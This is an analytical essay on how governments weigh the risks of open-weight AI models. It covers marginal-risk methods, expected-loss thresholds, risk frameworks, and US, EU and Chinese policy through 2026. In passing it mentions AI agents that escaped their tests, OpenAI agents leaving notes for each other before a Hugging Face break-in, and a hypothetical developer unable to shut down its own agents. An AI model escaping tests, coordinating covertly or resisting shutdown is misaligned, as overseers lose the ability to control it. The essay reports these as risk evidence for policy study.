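By January 2025 there was broad agreement that officials should judge open models by their marginal risk, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A year earlier, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had divided the job into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
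2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State what is uncertain and what the analysis assumes.

Kapoor and colleagues checked against these steps seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

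Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for attackers using AI to find software flaws, because attackers already had fuzzers, defenders could use the same tools, and nobody had shown that a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. The marginal risk was considerable for people making fake sexual images of someone they know, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and there were already victims. Many of these image models run on a phone, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop them spreading. They recommended acting against the specially adapted versions and the distribution of the images.

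The sixth step, stating the assumptions behind a verdict, has held up best. The 2024 verdict on software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 puts that last assumption in doubt, and an official who had kept the 2024 analysis would know to check it again.

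The result also depends heavily on which tools a criminal already has, because GLM-5.3 helps a criminal without access to Claude Mythos Preview much more than one with access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can also compound over many releases. If every release raised the total risk by 5 per cent, 15 releases would double it.

An official could instead compare every new model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. This would show the whole increase in risk, but forbidding the sixteenth release would still prevent only the last 5 per cent. She needs the total to decide how much to spend on defences, and the marginal risk to judge what a restriction would achieve.

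Kapoor and colleagues say their method isn't enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they set aside AI takeover, which they call speculative. Someone could try to extend their six steps to loss of control. The threat would be a careless holder of the weights, and the existing risk would include that from closed developers, whose agents have already escaped their tests. But the fourth step requires evidence, and the clearest evidence that a published superintelligence can escape would come only after one had done so. Even for more familiar dangers, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

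### How likely would a catastrophe have to be?

Another method is to multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that openness would release an uncontrolled superintelligence, and *L* the loss if it did. Let *c* be the loss from restricting open models if AI is a normal technology, including weaker competition and research. Let *q* be the chance that restriction would prevent the catastrophe.

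If the government allows open models, the expected loss is *pL*. If it restricts them, there is a 1 − *p* chance that AI is normal and the country has paid *c* for nothing. There is also a chance of *p*(1 − *q*) that the catastrophe happens despite the restriction. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. This ignores the cost of restriction in the world with the superintelligence, where it would be small beside *L*. Restriction is the better choice when:

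*p* > *c* / (*c* + *qL*)

Suppose the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the cost of restriction, so *c* = 1 and *L* = 99. If restriction is certain to work, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If it has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. Other values give these thresholds:

| Loss from the catastrophe (*c* = 1) | Restriction certain to work | 1 in 10 chance | 1 in 100 chance |
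|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 990 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Making a restriction ten times less likely to work raises the threshold as much as making the catastrophe ten times smaller. An American ban alone would leave the leading Chinese models available, so it would be less likely to work than a joint ban with China. If the American ban had a 1 in 100 chance of working and the joint ban had a 1 in 10 chance, someone who put *p* at 10 per cent and *L* at 99 should oppose the American ban and support the joint one. People may therefore disagree about open weights only because they disagree about what one government can do, even if they agree about superintelligence.

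*p* should cover only catastrophes that openness would cause. Someone who expects a closed company to lose control first should use a lower figure, because a later open release would change little. The formula also assumes that restriction can't make a catastrophe more likely. But if Buterin is right that the worst danger is one developer far ahead of the rest, a restriction that widened the lead might raise the risk. *q* would then be effectively negative, and no value of *p* could justify the restriction.

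The value of *L* can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. If *L* includes everyone who might ever live, it could be a billion times *c*. A restriction with a 1 in 10 chance of working would then be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 100 million. By this reasoning, almost any restriction on almost any technology would be worthwhile.

### What if nobody can know the probabilities?

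In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making AI policy. They accept probabilities based on records of similar events, such as an insurer's estimate of car accidents, or on a precise model, such as a poker player's calculation from the rules and the cards. Neither basis exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters offer personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert puts *p* at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, most plausible thresholds lie between the two estimates, and a policymaker can't use the formula to decide which expert to believe.

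They have the same doubts about the other quantities. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits a country would lose by restricting AI, and nonproliferation might make catastrophes more likely. How bad extinction would be depends on a person's moral values.

The formula still has more modest uses. It makes explicit that an official who allows open models is acting as though *p* were below the threshold, and it shows her where research would help. She may never learn *p*, but she can investigate *q* by asking how many developers a ban would reach and whether other governments would join it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, she can't use someone's guess at *p* to justify forbidding a company to publish.

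Their reason is partly moral. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model limits freedom in this way, but paying for defences against AI doesn't. They think this helps explain the resistance to a proposed AI safety law in California. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who found the justification for the law unconvincing.

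Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests for a policy. The first, value pluralism, is that the policy should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values. The second, robustness, is that it should still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Incident reporting passes both tests easily. A ban on publishing weights fails the robustness test because it would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

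But government support for the most capable open models fails that test too, because it could do harm if AI is not a normal technology. Support differs from a ban only on value pluralism, because only the ban takes away a freedom. That is a better argument for leaving developers alone than for subsidising them, so a government could consistently refuse both to ban a powerful open model and to pay for one.

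The moral argument could also support restrictions. Someone who believes that a company's next release might kill her can reasonably object to having that risk imposed on her. Governments do restrict research when experts disagree about the danger, as with experiments that make flu viruses more contagious. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that viruses have escaped from laboratories before, while nobody has lost control of a superintelligence. The strength of the justification therefore depends on the available evidence, which could change.

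For this reason, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Officials could pay researchers from opposing camps to design studies together and tell them in advance which findings would influence policy. When comparing policies, officials could also consider what each would reveal about AI's risks.

### Weighing a model against society's defences

A newer proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), tries to account for both a model's danger and the strength of the defences around it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3 and so has an interest in rules that let it keep publishing its models.

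Tse and colleagues consider three sources of danger:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people run the model. It varies far more for an open model, which might end up in a hospital or in an unsupervised personal project.
- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from a criminal to a flaw in the model's training.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible, especially skills without which a particular attack would fail.

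They weigh these against society's resilience, so a release crosses the threshold when the three dangers together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable two years later, if hospitals had repaired their systems and DNA companies had begun screening every order. Building such defences would also let a government allow more open releases.

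Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could make from it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would also set a lower maximum capability for open models than for closed ones, because one team that removes the safeguards can publish the result for everyone else.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should limit access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But the model's published safeguards were easy to bypass, so the staged release gave defenders some notice without making the model much safer.

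The framework has no formula for comparing danger with resilience. It relies on an overall judgement, which the developer would usually make. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer with a product to launch has a reason to choose the green zone.

It is also unclear whose resilience developers should consider when deciding whether to publish a model. Once a model is public, people can use it against a well-defended bank in Singapore or a rural clinic with no security staff. If developers went by average resilience, the weakest places would suffer most. If they waited until the weakest places were ready, they might never publish a capable model, and the clinic would lose the benefits too. Wealthier countries could ease this problem by helping others improve their defences.

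Tse and colleagues would also require less testing the further a model is behind the best closed models. That saves effort, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its rank. If closed models improve quickly, a model that trails far behind them in 2028 could still be more dangerous than any model from 2026. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review their thresholds as total risk grows.

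The largest gap is loss of control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their method, like that of Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, is made for dangers that leave evidence. It can help a government decide about hacking or biological weapons, but not about loss of control, the danger on which the two camps most disagree.

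### A decision nobody can reverse

Narayanan and Kapoor advise supporting open models cautiously and being ready to change course, but that advice is hard to follow because nobody can recall published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from a hosting site still significantly hinders many casual users, though not determined ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that because a release is permanent, everything a developer does beforehand matters more.

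If a developer can publish a model later but cannot withdraw it once published, waiting has value because the developer may learn something in the meantime. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 99, and a few months of testing would have an even chance of revealing the danger in time. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 99, or about 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself causes a loss of 0.1. If the tests have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the danger, waiting prevents an expected loss of about 0.05, which is less than the loss from the delay, and the developer might as well publish at once. Waiting therefore has little value unless someone uses the time to learn or repair something.

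Waiting can also do lasting harm. If customers spend two years building their products around a few closed services, some open developers may go out of business, and lifting the restriction won't bring them back. These losses are harder to reverse than they look, though not as permanent as releasing a model.

The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is that publishing one model exposes only that model's abilities and doesn't commit anyone to publishing the next. Nobody believes that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a superintelligence, so a government can tolerate it and still try to stop a later model that looks much more dangerous. On this view, governments only need to judge the next model, which is far easier than predicting what AI will be like in 2035.

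This argument is persuasive, with two qualifications. First, others can keep developing a model after its release, so a reviewer has to consider what it might become after another year of progress in training methods. Second, somebody has to recognise the dangerous model before its developer publishes it, because blocking the next release is of little use once that model is out. A cautious government would stop releases a step or two early, and would sometimes block a safe model.

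### What both camps would count as a sign

Release-by-release decisions work only if officials know what to look for. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay for *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and two other forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the five together. They had expected to disagree sharply about the next few years, but found that their predictions largely overlapped.

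Much of the agreement concerns what they call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. All five think AI will be more or less a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies built and deployed it within ten years, the result wouldn't be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed. The forecasters thought strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive within ten years, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

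This turns a dispute about the nature of AI into one about what will happen by when. A minister can act without settling the first dispute, but she needs signs that strong AGI is getting close, and the essay rules out some obvious candidates. All five thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on every ability test that leading developers were then using. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't change their minds if it did, because they think such tests are weak evidence of whether AI can do a real job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models were mastering, within months, tests that researchers had meant to be difficult for years. A perfect score may therefore be better evidence that a test is out of date than that strong AGI has arrived.

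Failures at simple tasks aren't reassuring either. None of the five forecasters would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029, and they thought strong AGI could still arrive a few years later.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. If each of ten releases had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none, so we could hardly distinguish this risk from zero after ten uneventful releases. Those releases would be even weaker evidence about the next model, which would be more capable.

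Better evidence would come from experiments and accidents. If untrained people could complete difficult work with viruses with a current model's help, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely less on the need for practical skill. If a closed developer tried for weeks to shut down its own agents and failed, that would be a strong reason not to publish a similar model. Evidence could also favour openness. Releases would be safer if safeguards survived months of retraining by experts, or if hospitals became clearly faster at repairing their software.

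The five also agree on some precautions that don't depend on any sign. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and current AI shouldn't independently control critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. A government can't make everyone who holds an open model follow this rule, but it can impose it on a power company, whichever model the company uses.

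### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The sign that most clearly separates the camps is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would produce superintelligence, but they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. Outsiders can't easily observe this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies.

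In September 2026 Anthropic published such a figure in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The increase is striking even if the exact figure is doubtful. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI instantly did the work that used to take a quarter of a project's hours, and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only a third faster.

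*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating if companies added no more researchers or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates by itself only if the first effect is stronger.

By one calculation, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to sustain the pace of progress. A rough estimate from the same source is about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. The calculation assumes that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points. At 15 per cent a point, this would make research nearly twice as productive, which is about what the next doubling would require. At 9 per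 cent, research would become only about one and a half times as productive, so the next doubling would take longer unless the company added people or chips.

Anthropic's figure and this estimate can both be right, because AI might lead a quarter of the work while people, or a shortage of chips for experiments, hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that their estimate is uncertain, because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which range from 1.4 times in one survey to about 4 times in Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview. They think the 9 per cent has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

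Acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become very good at making training more efficient without improving as quickly at medicine, business or other fields. The normal technology view could then be wrong about AI research and still be right about the economy for some time. Even narrow acceleration would be a warning about open weights, because anyone with a published model could use the same AI skills to improve it.

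Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without giving away their methods. The most useful include how quickly their training methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A government that received these figures every few months could see the return per point approaching 15 per cent. Without them, it has to rely on what companies choose to announce.

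### What fits into four months?

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new ability on the day of its release, and open models are four months behind. The government then has about 17 weeks before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

Testing uses up some of those weeks. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 almost five weeks after Z.ai began selling access to the model. If a dangerous closed model took as long to assess, 12 weeks would remain. Recognising an unexpected danger can take longer. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in ten weeks after they left their first note for one another. A similar delay would leave seven weeks to decide on a response, put it into law and persuade developers in other countries to comply.

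No ordinary legislature works fast enough to act within a four-month warning period. The major American regulations that Marchant and Stevens describe take at least six years, 18 times as long. The president can move much faster under existing powers, but the June order against Anthropic showed how clumsy a hurried restriction can be. To use those four months well, a government would need legal power, testers and a workable procedure in place before the warning came, as well as an understanding with China.

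Governments could also get earlier warning by requiring companies to report a dangerous ability as soon as their own staff find it. If that happened two months before release, the warning would grow from four months to six. Officials could also act at a lower level of ability. Epoch puts the four-month lag at about 8 points on its index, so a threshold set 8 points below the feared level might give four extra months, though it would also cause more false alarms. The extra time would shrink if progress sped up, which is when it would matter most. If progress became twice as fast, closed models would cover those 8 points in two months.

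Open-weight developers can also allow more time for testing before release. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, which was too short for CAISI to finish its assessment. If Z.ai had waited five weeks, officials could have read the assessment while the company could still decide not to publish. The extra three weeks would have done defenders little harm, since they could already buy access, and a government can ask for such a delay without deciding which view of AI is right.

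## What have governments decided about open-weight models?

At the end of 2026, companies could still legally publish the weights of a capable model in the United States, the European Union and China. American officials had considered restricting Chinese models, but Congress and the White House put more effort into promoting American ones. The European Union imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed. China's government encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights. Rivalry between the United States and China shaped most of these choices, fear of misuse shaped some, and concern about loss of control shaped few.

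### Two early American answers

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the study in July 2024. It judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to act, perhaps by restricting access to a model.

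Narayanan and Kapoor gave similar advice the following year. The NTIA's version has the same weakness as theirs, because nobody can withdraw a model once its release has supplied the evidence.

The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan left developers free to decide whether to publish their models' weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its main reason was that a country gains influence when businesses and universities around the world build on its open models. The plan proposed making it easier for startups and academics to get computing power, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models.

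The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong open-weight model, six months earlier. The NTIA had treated geopolitics as one of several considerations, but by 2025 geopolitics had become the main argument for openness.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

That argument became awkward in July 2026, when the most discussed open model was Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration then considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

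Twenty-five companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter promoted by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 24 July. They compared open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs most of the internet. They asked policymakers to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

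The signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Officials could apply that standard much more easily to hacking than to loss of control.

Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. They included companies that sell chips or host models, and venture-capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, which invest in startups that want cheap models. The signatures of Google and OpenAI are harder to explain, since a ban on Chinese models would have protected their closed products. Both companies abstained at first and signed over the following weekend. Signing committed them to very little, because the letter didn't call for any company to publish a model.

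### What Anthropic asked for instead

Anthropic didn't sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not address the threats he worries about. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Publication is irrelevant to that danger, since the worst model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the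 models will have serious alignment problems, and he thinks open weights may make these risks worse. But legitimate American companies are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model, so banning their use of it would do nothing to stop the people who would.

He asked for three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks China can't overtake American models without American chips.
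- **Distillation.** The government should deter copying on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

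Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global, so China's government would have to agree. He thinks it might, because a biological weapon made with AI would threaten China too.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these measures, because the first two would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. The third could favour it too. If testers count what a model can do after somebody removes its safeguards, the test will be harder for an open model to pass than for an equally capable closed one. Nvidia has the opposite interest on chip curbs. It made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

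Despite their quarrel, both sides oppose a ban and want capable models tested. The signatories value open release partly because it lets many outsiders do the testing, while Amodei wants the testing finished before release, so that a bad result can still prevent publication.

### Testing closed models first

The White House chose a weaker version of testing. In June President Trump signed an order that let the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August officials showed the leading AI companies a framework for those examinations. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by China's state news agency, describes a voluntary scheme for closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. American open-weight models were exempt at first, though officials might include them later if the models' abilities jumped. Dahlkamp,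 Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework.

The scheme didn't ask Chinese developers to submit their models either. American government testers examine Chinese open-weight models, but they may finish after the models are available to download, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3.

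If the aim is to catch irreversible mistakes, the framework should give priority to testing open-weight models, because unlike closed models they can't be withdrawn after release. Instead, officials test closed models and exempt open ones. The exemption makes more sense if officials mainly want advance warning. Closed models reach each new ability first, so testing them gives some warning of what open models will do a few months later. The exemption also spares American open developers a burden that their Chinese rivals don't carry.

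### Congress and the Chinese models

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August to promote American open models, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from his office, the Commerce Department would look for barriers to the use of these models and develop policies to remove them. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" and publicly compare their cost, performance and adoption with those of American ones. The bill wouldn't prohibit anyone from publishing or downloading a model.

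PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), a legislation-tracking page, lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the bill's sponsors of double standards for promoting open models at home while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The complaint has some basis, since only models from American developers can count as "qualified" open models under the bill.

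*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration still hadn't punished any Chinese developer for distillation by mid-October. In November, officials were discussing a milder idea, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and one of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

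### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November two House committees with Republican chairmen published the results of a seven-month inquiry. In its announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China says the two committees examined where the models come from, how American companies acquire them, and whether those companies have a good American alternative. The committees took evidence from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

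*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the companies chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per fragment of text. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run a model on their own machines. The figures could also overstate it, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for the cheapest model.

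The joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI will be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

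They also raised the risk of misuse. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious addition to the few known crimes involving open-weight models.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies. The committees also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing and guaranteed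 government customers. American open developers would also get a lawful way to train on the outputs of closed American models. Uren approves of the programme but expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be horrified by the training provision.

These proposals might reduce dependence on China, but they would do much less about misuse. Conditions on federal contracts wouldn't affect criminals, and an American model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills would be just as useful to them as the Chinese one. If the programme succeeded, it would also increase the number of capable open-weight models.

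### What may change in 2027

Software companies were still worried about restrictions in December, when the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group stressed that these models lower costs across many industries.

Congress was moving faster on chips. Eastland reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department also issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Washington had therefore done more about chips than about Amodei's other two requests.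 A scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had added to the pressure to act.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts closer scrutiny of American companies that host Chinese open-weight models.

### Why the European exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts open-source developers from the first two requirements. The legislators reasoned that open models support research and innovation, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the design and instructions for use has already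 revealed much of what the documents would contain. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, because weights reveal very little about the training data.

The licence also has to allow people to use, modify and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidance excludes licences that limit use based on the number of users. GLM-5.3's MIT licence should meet this condition. But the House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a model released under those terms would probably lose the exemption.

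The Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover the duties attached to systemic risk, which in the Act means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, because publishing a dangerous model's weights doesn't make it less dangerous. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble also recognises that compliance may be harder to secure after an open release. A developer therefore has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it, which can give officials time to talk to the developer before publication.

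The compute threshold is the law's weak point. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 would fall below even this lower threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but only if it is aware of the model.

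The Act requires a developer above the threshold to keep systemic risks down throughout the model's life, but after publication the developer can no longer change other people's copies. It has to build its case for safety before release, and the law doesn't settle how strong that case must be. The Commission can order a model off the European market but can't recall copies from private servers.

### China's promotion of open models

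The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's cabinet, the State Council, has directed the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses while charging very little. The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with an ecosystem that customers find hard to leave. Global Times describes China's approach more favourably, saying the country pursues open, inclusive cooperation and opposes technology blockades.

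Both accounts fit a country that wants foreigners to use its models, but China's interests could change. The committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions might widen the lag between open and closed models more than any American policy has. Western companies that rely on new Qwen or Kimi releases would also learn how much their independence had depended on the Chinese government's goodwill.

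For now, precautions depend heavily on the developer. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which it could monitor how customers used the model. It then published them under the MIT licence, giving up its technical control and most of its legal control on the same day. The licence has no list of forbidden uses. Such a list would have given Z.ai grounds to act against a company that sold a hacking service based on the model.

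The two weeks also had no published test attached to them, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would have led Z.ai to cancel.

### Tying release to proof of safety

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose the missing test. Evidence about a model's safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure, would determine how widely its developer may release it. A developer might first sell access through its own service, then let approved researchers study the weights on secure machines, and publish the weights only after independent evaluators had tried to remove the safeguards and measured what the altered model could do. A model that helped people build biological weapons might never move beyond sale through the developer's service.

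The recommendations are for developers, evaluators, policymakers and the bodies that write technical standards. With a common standard, a careful company would at least know that its rivals faced the same questions.

The tiered proposal differs from the NTIA's approach mainly in the burden of proof. The NTIA would leave a model unrestricted until somebody showed that it added significant danger, whereas Özcan and colleagues would keep an advanced model's weights private until somebody showed that the danger was manageable. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong. When it is weak, as it usually is for a new ability, the NTIA's rule favours publication and the tiered rule favours waiting.

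The tiered rule is hardest to apply to loss of control, because nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable system will stay under control no matter who downloads it. The rule might therefore keep the best models closed indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence would welcome that, while Narayanan and Kapoor would worry about the power it gave to a few companies. Chinese developers would also have to follow the rule, by obligation or by choice, for it to have much effect on what people can download.

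### A bargain over antitrust

The Manhattan Institute makes the opposite complaint, that American companies publish too little. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese releases used one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American releases.

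The leading American laboratories keep even their older models private, partly because they fear distillation. They have also asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a guarantee against liability that would let them work together against theft, distillation and other security threats. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, so laboratories that shared the details of suspicious accounts, for example, might otherwise be accused of collusion.

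Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that didn't want the protection could carry on as before.

Each model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the laboratory's most valuable work. The Manhattan Institute thinks such models exist, though it admits that the range is narrow. For example, if evaluators decided that GLM-5.3's hacking skills were too dangerous to publish, every American release would have to be weaker at hacking than a Chinese model that anyone can already download. If they approved a model with similar skills because GLM-5.3 was already public, the evaluation would add little protection, and each country could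 use the other's releases to justify its own.

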